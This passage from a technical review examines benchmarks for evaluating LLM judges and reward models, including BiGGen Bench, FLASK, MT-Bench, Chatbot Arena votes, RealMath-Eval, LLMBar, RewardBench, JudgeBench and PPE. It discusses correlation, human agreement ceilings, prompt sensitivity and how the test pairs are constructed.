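Eighteen of the co-authors and ten native speakers of other languages wrote the first 385 items. GPT-4 generated about as many more, using the hand-written items as examples, and two co-authors checked each item. Each item has a prompt, a reference answer, a criterion and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.

The human reference scores come from crowd workers, who graded four models' responses to the 695 items outside the multilingual group. Workers qualified only if their scores on a few trial items correlated with GPT-4's at 0.6 or higher. Kim, Suk and colleagues used this test to keep out careless raters, and none of 1,000 simulated raters who always gave scores near 3 passed it. But the test could also exclude careful people who disagreed with GPT-4, so the human scores are not fully independent of GPT-4's and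 may favour judges that grade as GPT-4 does.

Kim, Suk and colleagues found that judges agreed with people most when given the item's own criterion, less when given a general criterion, and least when given FLASK's skill criteria. This contradicts FLASK's result, probably because each study's results favoured the kind of rubric its human raters had used. A judge given a different criterion from the raters is assessing something different, so it should be expected to agree with them less.

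### One BiGGen Bench item from rubric to correlation

One of the refinement items asks the model to fix a short Python function. The function should find the missing number in a list of consecutive integers, and the test list is 3, 7, 1, 2, 8, 4, 5. It sets n to the length of the list, adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and subtracts the sum of the list. Here n is 7, so the result is 28 − 30 = −2. Because one number is missing, n should be 8, which gives the right answer: 36 − 30 = 6. (The item as published gives the faulty output as −1.0, although the code prints −2.0. Even items that people have checked can contain errors.)

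The criterion is whether the response correctly revises the code to find the missing number. The score descriptions below are illustrative.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code is unchanged or no longer runs |
| 2 | The code gives a wrong answer, and the explanation misses the cause |
| 3 | The explanation finds the cause, but the code still gives a wrong answer |
| 4 | The code returns 6 for this list but would fail on others |
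| 5 | The code finds the missing number in any such list |

Now suppose that a person and a judge score four responses:

| Response | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sets n to the length of the list plus one | 5 | 5 |
| Sets n to 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Explains that the list is one number short, but subtracts one from n | 3 | 3 |
| Removes the minus sign from the old result | 2 | 3 |

The person's average is 3.5 and the judge's is 4. Using the formula for Pearson correlation,

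r = [(1.5)(1) + (0.5)(1) + (−0.5)(−1) + (−1.5)(−1)] / √(5 × 4) = 4 / 4.47 ≈ 0.89.

The judge scores two of the four answers too high and still reaches 0.89. It would also be poor at picking the best answer, because it gives the same score to a general fix and one that works only for this list.

A researcher would normally pool these scores with scores from many other items before calculating the correlation, which can hide a more serious failure. Suppose that people give two responses to an easy prompt 4 and 5, and two responses to a hard prompt 1 and 2. The judge gives the same responses 5 and 4, then 2 and 1. The pooled correlation is 0.8 because the judge gives lower scores on the hard prompt, as people do, yet it scores the worse response higher on both prompts. A good correlation on any of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well at best-of-N selection, where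 all the responses answer the same prompt.

### Human scores and GPT-4 scores

A judge whose scores correlate highly with human scores orders responses much as those raters did. If the reference scores come from GPT-4 instead, a high correlation means that the judge follows GPT-4's ordering, including where GPT-4 was wrong. GPT-4 was only a moderately good stand-in for people. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPT-4 scores supplied with the benchmarks correlate with the human scores at 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and 0.69 on FLASK.

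If a judge has a correlation of a with GPT-4, and GPT-4 has a correlation of b with people, the judge's own correlation with people can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.75 and b = 0.69, the range runs from 0.04 to almost 1. If the judge's departures from GPT-4 are unrelated to human opinion, its correlation with people will be ab, or about 0.52. The correlation will be higher if the judge corrects some of GPT-4's mistakes. Human scores are needed to tell which is true.

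*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested the same judges against both kinds of score. These are its results when the judges scored on a ten-point scale:

| Judge | BiGGen Bench, human | BiGGen Bench, GPT-4 | FLASK, human | FLASK, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

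On BiGGen Bench, correlations with GPT-4's scores are much higher than correlations with human scores. Some of that gap may come from differences in the responses scored, since GPT-4 scored about 25 times as many as people did. On FLASK, where the two sets are the same size, neither kind of score gives consistently higher correlations. No fixed correction would therefore convert a correlation with GPT-4 into one with people.

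Readers therefore have to check which scores a paper used. Li, Dou and colleagues used human scores for FLASK and BiGGen Bench, but scores from the newer GPT-4.1 for MT-Bench. *Atla Selene Mini* describes its results on all three benchmarks as correlations with "ground-truth scores", which could mean human or model scores. For MT-Bench they are almost certainly a GPT model's scores, because the 320-response set has no human ones. For BiGGen Bench they are probably human, because GPT-4o-mini's result (0.605) is close to the 0.61 to 0.63 that Li, Dou and colleagues found between GPT-4o's scores and human ones.

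### Results for judges from 2024 and 2025

*Atla Selene Mini* (January 2025) compares small judges on all three benchmarks. The first two rows show what Selene Mini's training added to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Judge | MT-Bench | FLASK | BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.505 | 0.448 | 0.452 |
| Selene Mini (8B) | 0.746 | 0.613 | 0.584 |
| SFR-LLaMA-3.1-8B-Judge | 0.710 | 0.520 | 0.590 |
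| GPT-4o-mini | 0.700 | 0.615 | 0.605 |

Training improved Llama's correlation by 0.24 on MT-Bench, 0.17 on FLASK and 0.13 on BiGGen Bench. The gain was largest on MT-Bench, the only one of the three whose reference scores came from a GPT model. The training may have partly taught Selene Mini to score like GPT models, but MT-Bench is also the smallest benchmark, so its result is the noisiest.

The best single judge that Kim, Suk and colleagues tested on BiGGen Bench was an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.623 with human scores. Combining five judges by majority vote raised this only to 0.627. GPT-4 Turbo did best on grounding (0.718) and worst on theory of mind (0.478), where raters judge how well a response captures what a character believes or feels.

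These figures look less modest once we account for human disagreement. Among workers on the trial items, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.59 for reasoning-like grounding tasks to 0.90 for instruction following. If 0.69 is roughly the reliability of one person's scores, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with them would be only about √0.69, or 0.83. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was three quarters of that.

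Li, Dou and colleagues tested somewhat newer judges in 2025, without showing them reference answers. On BiGGen Bench, the correlation with human scores was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for both Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would score.

### Changing the scoring prompt

Li, Dou and colleagues also tested whether a judge's scores depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. They ran five judges on MT-Bench, FLASK, BiGGen Bench and Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 single-turn questions. The standard prompt listed the score descriptions from 1 to 5 and contained no reference answer. They then reversed or shuffled the descriptions, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). These are the results on BiGGen Bench for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge:

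| Prompt | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 0.615 | – | 0.542 |
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.623 | 46.2% | 0.559 |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 0.630 | 34.9% | 0.511 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.606 | 30.5% | 0.520 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.617 | 33.0% | 0.517 |

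Reversing the descriptions changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but its correlation with human scores rose slightly. Most of the changes were small, and the average change was 1.15 points. Changes like these have little effect on how thousands of responses rank, though they could change how many reach a pass mark.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend reversing the descriptions or using letters or Roman numerals, and advise against random order. The evidence for this is weak. Random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BiGGen Bench, and letters lowered the correlation for both judges in the table. Many of the differences are between 0.01 and 0.02, and the standard error of a single correlation on 2,780 responses is about 0.01. A safer conclusion is that researchers should keep the prompt fixed when they compare scores.

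Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. When the prompt included one labelled as worth 5, GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores on both FLASK and BiGGen Bench. This also produced some of the study's highest correlations with human scores, which fits FLASK's finding that reference answers help. So a high rate of changed scores doesn't necessarily mean that a judge has got worse. Reference answers labelled 1 to 4 were more of a problem, because DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give scores close to the label.

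### Reference scores above the midpoint

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the average reference score is above 3, the midpoint of the scale, on all the single-rating benchmarks, ranging from 3.17 for GPT-4's scores on BiGGen Bench to 4.15 on Vicuna Bench. This makes a generous judge look better on measures of absolute error. On FLASK, a judge that gave every response a 4 would have a root-mean-square error of only 1.1 points against the human scores, despite providing no information. Correlation avoids this problem because it is undefined for a judge that always gives the same score.

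But correlation does not penalise scores that are too high either, and judges often give them. When models in the same study scored responses out of ten without a reference answer, Qwen2.5 and Selene-1 70B averaged between 7 and 8 even on the responses that GPT-4 had rejected. In the experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, yet its scores still had a correlation of 0.58 with human scores on BiGGen Bench.

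The skew is mild on BiGGen Bench, where the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 and so must include many low ones, but it is a bigger concern on FLASK and Vicuna Bench. A developer who needs a judge to catch bad responses should separately check how it scores responses that people rated 1 or 2.

### RealMath-Eval and human solutions

Language models wrote all the responses that judges score in MT-Bench, FLASK and BiGGen Bench. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on human work instead in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected handwritten high-school exam solutions on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives, converted them to text, and sampled 16 solutions to each of 14 problems. Experts marked all 224 with step-by-step rubrics. About 26% of the solutions were weak, 43% middling and 30% strong, so judges could not do well by assuming that most answers were good.

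Each judge received the problem, a reference solution with its marking scheme, and the student's solution. It had to reason through the steps before giving a mark. Mao and colleagues report the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) Σ (judge's mark − expert's mark)²,

which, unlike a correlation, rises when a judge is consistently too generous.

| Marker | Mean squared error | Same mark as the expert | Wrong by 2 or more marks |
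|---|---|---|---|
| Second human marker (50 solutions) | 0.18 | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A squared error of 2.96 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.7 marks, compared with 0.4 for the second human marker. Because the human markers agreed closely, vague rubrics cannot explain much of the judges' error. These judges were a generation newer than those in the studies of FLASK and BiGGen Bench, although squared errors and correlations are not directly comparable.

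Mao and colleagues examined the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two marks. In 26 of them, it disagreed with the expert about how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit that the solution had not earned. For example, if a student made a calculation error, Gemini might award marks for later reasoning that was not there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a condition that the student never checked. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. Gemini mostly rewarded solutions for being roughly right, while the experts applied the marking scheme strictly.

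To test whether human work was harder to mark, the researchers had language models imitate students and write 224 solutions to the same problems, which experts also marked. On these solutions, Gemini's error fell from 2.96 to 1.24, Qwen's from 2.67 to 1.42 and GPT-5.2's from 5.28 to 2.55. DeepSeek's barely changed, from 7.57 to 7.12, so its difficulty was mostly with marking in general.

The researchers attribute the gap in marking to students making more varied and less predictable mistakes than models do. When they converted the faulty passages into numerical representations of meaning, the models' errors fell into a few regular patterns, while the students' were spread out. They also measured how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, could predict each next step in a faulty passage. For each step, they took the highest probability that Qwen3-8B gave to any token in what the writer wrote next,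 which came to about 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. Changing the surface style of the solutions did not close the gap, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in the reasoning than in the wording.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. A language model would probably find other models' text easier to predict whether or not that helped it to mark. A stronger test would check whether judges make larger errors on the less predictable solutions within the student group. Whatever the cause, the gap matters to a developer choosing a judge to mark schoolwork, because three of the four judges had about twice the squared error on students' solutions as on imitations of them.

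## Benchmarks for pairwise choice labelled by human preference

In a human-preference benchmark, each item is a pair of responses to the same prompt, and the reference label is the response that people preferred. The best-known example is the 2023 set of human votes on MT-Bench answers. Researchers still test new judges on these votes, although the models that wrote the answers are obsolete.

### How people voted on MT-Bench

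Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 two-part questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The 58 labelers came from more than ten universities and earned $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. For each question, a labeler saw answers from two unnamed models picked at random and voted on the first turn, then on the second.

The labelers' instructions closely followed GPT-4's grading prompt. They listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but gave no weights. Labelers were also to ignore the length and order of the answers and to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions and look at a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions.

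Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on second-turn answers, and people agreed with each other 82% of the time. Both figures were almost the same as for the first turn. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. The 85% average would therefore have been higher if more of the pairs had been lopsided.

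Labelers who disagreed with GPT-4 then saw its explanation on the voting page. They judged the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right, because the labelers saw an argument for only one side.

### Chatbot Arena votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, and nobody pays them or gives them criteria for voting. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 votes from the site's first month and compared them with the verdicts of three judges:

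| Judge | Agreement with visitors, without ties | Agreement with visitors, with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 54% |
| Claude-v1 | 84% | 53% |

With ties excluded, the judges were within four points of one another, although GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3.5. They differed mostly in how often they picked a winner. GPT-4 and the visitor both picked one in 1,944 cases, compared with 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude-v1.

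*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper on the site, checked the quality of the votes by having two experts judge a random sample of the comparisons that had been voted on. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the two models in every sampled comparison.

| Agreement between | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Visitors and each expert | 72.8% and 77.8% | 73.8% and 83.1% |
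| GPT-4 and each expert | 81.0% and 78.5% | 76.3% and 79.3% |
| GPT-4 and visitors | 75.6% | 75.6% |

The paper concludes that the votes are of decent quality, and attributes most of the disagreement between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. A judge tested against these votes can therefore lose points for noticing errors that the voter missed. In the Llama comparisons, a judge that matched the first expert on every item would score 72.8% against the visitors' votes, lower than GPT-4 did.

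### Auto-J, LFQA, HHH and InstruSum

Papers on judge models often report four smaller preference sets as well. The sets differ in what counts as the better response.

The Auto-J test set covers the widest range of tasks. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test the paper's own judge model, Auto-J. It has 1,392 pairs, 24 for each of 58 scenarios such as planning, summarising and writing code. Most of the labels come from existing preference data, including Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench, and sets on summarisation and safety, so the raters worked under different instructions and "better" doesn't mean the same thing across the set. A paper that reports results on MT-Bench, Arena votes and Auto-J may also count some votes twice.

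About 27% of the labels in the Auto-J test set are ties, so a judge that never declares a tie can score at most 73%. A judge that always chose the first response would score 37%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 62.3%, Auto-J 55.0% and ChatGPT 42.7%. GPT-4's score may be too low because Li, Sun and colleagues trained Auto-J only on pairs where GPT-4 had agreed with the human label, then left those pairs out of the test set. In scenarios with few pairs to begin with, this would have raised the share of test pairs that GPT-4 got wrong.

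Experts labelled the answers in LFQA (long-form question answering). For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to choose the better of two long answers and explain why. The questions came from Reddit forums where people ask for simple explanations or put questions to historians. In 75 of the 140 pairs, a GPT-3 model wrote one answer and a Reddit user wrote the other, while Reddit users wrote both answers in the remaining 65. Each question took an expert 15 to 30 minutes, and the set contains only 260 judgments. *LFQA-E* (2024) criticises an expert-labelled set of this size for being small and for taking its reference answers from Reddit instead of experts.

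HHH stands for "helpful, honest and harmless", the aims that *A General Language Assistant* (2021) sets for a language model. The better response in each pair is the one that fits those aims, so HHH tests a judge's agreement with them more than with popular taste.

InstruSum is narrower still. It has 100 human-written examples, each with an article and an instruction saying what the summary should cover or do, according to Yale NLP's *InstruSum* data page. Raters assess how good a summary is for that request. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the set, tested 40 combinations of models and grading methods and found that none aligned strongly with the human raters.

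These are the accuracies that *Atla Selene Mini* reports for small judges in January 2025:

| Judge | LFQA | HHH | InstruSum | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.0% | 88.2% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Selene Mini (8B) | 68.8% | 90.0% | 73.2% | 57.6% |
| SFR-LLaMA-3.1-8B-Judge | 68.9% | 94.1% | 74.9% | 60.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 72.3% | 79.6% | 67.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.1% | 89.6% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

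Selene Mini, which was trained from Llama, scored 12 points higher than plain Llama on InstruSum but four points lower on LFQA. That drop could easily be noise. With 260 judgments, the 95% interval around a score of 70% is nearly six points either way, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst judges on LFQA. The other three sets separate the judges better, with gaps of 12 to 15 points.

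### Why scores bunch together

Judges bunch together most clearly on MT-Bench. In *Reliability without Validity*, all 21 judges had a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, and the eleven in seventh to seventeenth place were within 0.027 of one another. The 95% interval for a single kappa is roughly ±0.03, even if we treat the comparisons as independent, so the order of those eleven means little.

Successive OpenAI models also had nearly identical kappas. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-4.1 both had 0.451, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had 0.457. The study turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, but that cannot fully explain the similarity, because under the same settings the three models had kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 respectively on JudgeBench, where the answers are checkable.

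One cause is that people disagree, which limits how well any judge can do. Suppose that on every pair, each person has the same probability q of choosing the more popular answer. Two people then agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)²,

which gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If a fraction q of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair, a judge that always picks that answer will match a randomly chosen person with probability q, and no judge can do better without information about who is voting. Two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². On MT-Bench, people agreed on 81% of first-turn pairs without ties, so the limit q is about 89%. The limit is a little lower if some pairs are more contested than others. Individual labelers agreed with the majority 90% of the time, which is slightly above this limit, probably because the majority includes the labeler's own vote.

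The 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1% when the study left out human ties. If the labels are individual votes, the best judge was only about four points below the highest possible score. GPT-5.4's 83.6% would then mean that it chose the popular answer on about 93% of pairs, so a later model would have very little room to improve.

Almost any LLM judge can tell a good GPT-4 answer from a poor LLaMA-13B one, so pairs like this do little to distinguish better judges from worse ones. Closer pairs could in principle, but their human labels are the least reliable. A benchmark separates judges best when its pairs are hard to judge but people who look carefully still agree on the answer. MT-Bench probably has few such pairs.

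A single vote also mixes quality with taste. Xu and colleagues found that experts in the same field often chose different answers. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters, which ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They argue that experts can disagree without either being at fault, because one may care more about completeness and another about how easy the answer is to follow, and the task doesn't specify which matters more. A more capable judge cannot resolve such a disagreement.

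People's preferences also depend on who they are. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 from crowd workers on an earlier project, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the experts' choices twice as often as the crowd workers', while the crowd workers were more often swayed by whether an answer was short and specific. The two groups judged different questions, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, a judge trained to agree with one group might agree less with the other. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a much larger preference set for long answers, still lists poor understanding of what drives people's preferences as one of the field's main problems.

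### Predicting what users like

Preference data can still be a suitable benchmark when the judge's job is to predict preferences. A company choosing between two writing styles for its chatbot wants to know which one its users will prefer, and there is no answer key to check. Tests with answer keys can also miss differences that users care about. In the 2023 study, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B scored 47.0 and 52.1 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but 2.61 and 6.39 out of ten on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded their conversations.

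Closely bunched scores can also be useful when the goal is to predict human preference. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 80.9% of MT-Bench pairs without human ties, less than three percentage points below GPT-5.4. Its input price in April 2026 was about one seventeenth of GPT-5.4's, so a developer who only needs to predict this kind of vote might reasonably choose it.

For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes from July 2026 on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. Users described a website, game or other web application, tried versions built by two anonymous models, and voted for the one they preferred. Chi and colleagues argue that preference suits cases like this, where quality is subjective or hard to write down as requirements. They treat correctness separately, because people may prefer an application that is partly broken or dislike one that does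 everything they asked.

The researchers removed ties, applications that failed to build and pairs with nearly identical code. They also kept only votes from users who spent one to ten minutes trying the applications, which should exclude many careless votes. The sample leaves out users in the EU, the UK and several other European countries, so it may not reflect the preferences of people there.

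They then gave judges different amounts of information about each application. In the simplest version, the judge saw only the code. Another version added a screenshot, and the fullest added a recording of an AI agent using the application for up to 30 steps. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and its accuracy was the average across the two orders.

| What Gemini 3 Flash saw | Agreement with users |
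|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording of the application in use | 69.1% |

The gains make sense because the users had been playing with the applications, not reading the code. The 3.5-point improvement is also too large to be noise with nearly 7,000 pairs. But GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well with code alone as with the extra material.

A reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes agreed with users just over 70% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini did. Making the reward model larger helped only a little. In a separate experiment on games, models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters both reached 70.2%, and one with 27 billion reached 71.4%.

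It is hard to say whether 70% is good, because only one user voted on each pair. If two users would agree on 60% of these pairs, the formula above gives a limit of about 72%, which the reward model has almost reached. If they would agree on 70%, the limit is about 82%, and the model could still improve by about 12 points. Collecting a second and third vote on even a few hundred of the pairs would give a rough estimate of how often users agree.

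## Benchmarks for pairwise choice with a checkable right answer

Researchers can avoid the disagreement that limits scores on preference benchmarks by building pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. For example, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't, or one program passes its tests and the other fails. A judge that prefers the wrong answer has made a mistake, however well written that answer is.

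The main benchmarks of this kind are LLMBar, RewardBench, JudgeBench, PPE, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. They differ in where the wrong answers come from and how the label is decided.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the wrong answers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 pairs | Mostly polished answers to a different instruction | The researchers' own inspection |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Weaker models, buggy code, unsafe replies | Varies by subset |
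| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Failed attempts by the model that wrote the right answer | Answer keys and code tests |
| PPE, correctness half | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | As in JudgeBench | Answer keys and code tests |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts with 9 pairs each | Planted errors, failed attempts, unsafe or overcautious replies | Human checks, answer keys and code tests |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with 4 answers each | Varies by domain | Varies by domain |

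### Polished answers to the wrong instruction

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell if an answer does what the user asked. It has 100 natural pairs and 319 adversarial ones. The researchers took the natural pairs from existing preference data and edited or discarded any in which neither answer was objectively better.

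In the adversarial set, the wrong answer tends to look better than the right one. The researchers made the largest group, 134 pairs, as follows:

1. They took an instruction from an existing dataset and had a fairly weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B, answer it.
2. They found a similar but different instruction in the same dataset.
3. They used the dataset's answer to that second instruction, written by a stronger model or a person, as the wrong answer to the first.
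4. They showed the pair to four ChatGPT judges in both orders and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were right.
5. They checked the remaining pairs by hand, and fixed or discarded any without a clear winner.

For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the second instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 more, GPT-4 directly wrote a superficially good but unhelpful answer. The researchers constructed the last 46 themselves.

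The labels are much more reliable than human preferences. Two experts who had not built the pairs agreed on 75 of 80 sampled pairs (94%). With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the natural set and 73.1% on the adversarial set. The best prompt, which added rules and had GPT-4 write its own criteria and reference answer, raised the adversarial score to 82.8%.

Judges built on ChatGPT did no better than chance on the adversarial set, partly because step 4 removed pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model trained on human preferences scored only 38.0%, probably because it had learned to reward polished writing.

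### RewardBench's mixed pairs

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) combines pairs from many sources to test reward models. The last column gives the 2024 scores of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, then the leading open model.

| Section | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated on MT-Bench | From a weaker model, or poorly rated | 96.9% |
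| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar's right answer, or the higher-rated of two similar MT-Bench answers | LLMBar's wrong answer, or the lower-rated one | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | A human's maths solution, or working code | A model's faulty solution, or buggy code | 97.3% |

ArmoRM's overall score was 89.0. That score also includes, at half weight, a fifth section of older human-preference data, where ArmoRM reached 74.3%.

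All 419 LLMBar pairs are in RewardBench's Chat Hard section and make up 92% of it, so a paper that reports both benchmarks counts those pairs twice. RewardBench's labels also vary in how objective they are. Some record whether a program has a bug, which is a matter of fact, but many of the Chat labels started as ratings of open-ended answers, which people then checked.

The Reasoning section soon became too easy. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) think in *JudgeBench* that the likely cause is contamination, because developers often train reward models on the dataset behind the maths pairs. Another possible cause is that a person wrote every right answer in the maths pairs and a model wrote every wrong one, so a reward model could score well by learning to prefer human-written solutions.

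### Right and wrong answers from one model

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to be harder. They started from questions with known solutions: college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning and maths problems from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They then built the pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-4o answers each question several times.
2. A program checks each answer against the known solution, or tests it if it is code.
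3. For the exam, reasoning and maths questions, GPT-4o-mini also checks each answer, and the researchers drop any answer on which it disagrees with the program.
4. If a question still has at least one right and one wrong answer, the researchers pair one of each.

The third step removes answers that fail only because of their format. In one case, GPT-4o identified the correct jaw muscle, option I, but wrote "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII", so the program marked it wrong.

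The finished set has 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

One of the knowledge pairs is about a communication channel. The output is a signal plus independent random noise. The noise has a power of 1, and the average power of the output may not exceed 2. The question asks for the channel's capacity in bits, which is

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Because the signal and the noise are independent, their powers add up to the power of the output. So S + 1 = 2, which means that S = 1 and

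C = ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits.

GPT-4o got this right in one attempt. In another, it used the output power as the signal power, so it put S = 2 into the formula and got ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.7925 bits.

Both answers use the correct formula, contain no arithmetic errors and end with a clear result. They differ only in what they take S to be. A judge that checked only the formula and the arithmetic would accept both, and a voter without training in the subject would probably have to guess.

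Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders. The judge gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. If it picks a different answer each time, it gets no credit. A judge that flipped a coin each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%, so a judge that scores 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

### Why the same model writes both answers

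If two different models write the answers, a judge may be able to tell which is right from the style. Suppose that model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 30%, and that a researcher pairs a right answer from one with a wrong answer from the other. If their results are independent, the right answer comes from A with probability

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

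If model A wrote the right answer in about 90% of pairs, a judge that recognised and preferred A's style would score about 90% without checking anything. Having one model write both answers prevents this. It also removes any advantage for a judge that favours its own writing, and makes the wrong answer less likely to be obviously weak. In JudgeBench, right answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561, so a general preference for long answers doesn't help either.

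The drawback is that the pairs are especially hard for the model that wrote them. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. "JudgeBench" usually means the GPT-4o set, but a paper may have used the Claude set instead.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, applied the same idea on a larger scale in PPE. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly.) They used five tests: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH, GPQA for science, MBPP-Plus for code and IFEval for following instructions. Four fairly small models each answered up to 500 questions from each test, 32 times per question. In most cases the researchers dropped a question if fewer than 10%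 or more than 90% of a model's answers were right, partly to avoid correct lucky guesses. From each remaining set of 32 answers, they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer.

PPE shows that length can still be a clue to the right answer when one model writes both answers. Its tests include a baseline that always picks the longer answer. This baseline scored between 48% and 52% on four of the tests, about the same as guessing, but only 31% on the coding pairs. Always picking the shorter program would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, while Claude 3.5 scored 54% on the same pairs.

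### Early scores on JudgeBench and PPE

These are some of the JudgeBench results that Tan and colleagues report:

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, writing its own answer first | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 80.9% |

The best reward model in 2024 averaged 69% on PPE's correctness pairs, and Claude 3.5 averaged 68%. No judge scored above 63% on the science questions.

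Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models can match much more powerful language models. But their scoring rule gives no credit for a pair if the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, which favours these reward models because their verdicts never change. The company Skywork trained a generative judge and a reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The generative judge scored 53.4% and the reward model 62.3%. However, the generative judge changed its verdict on 18.9% of the pairs, each time choosing correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. Half credit for these pairs would raise its score to 62.9%, slightly above the reward model's.

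### Varying style and content separately

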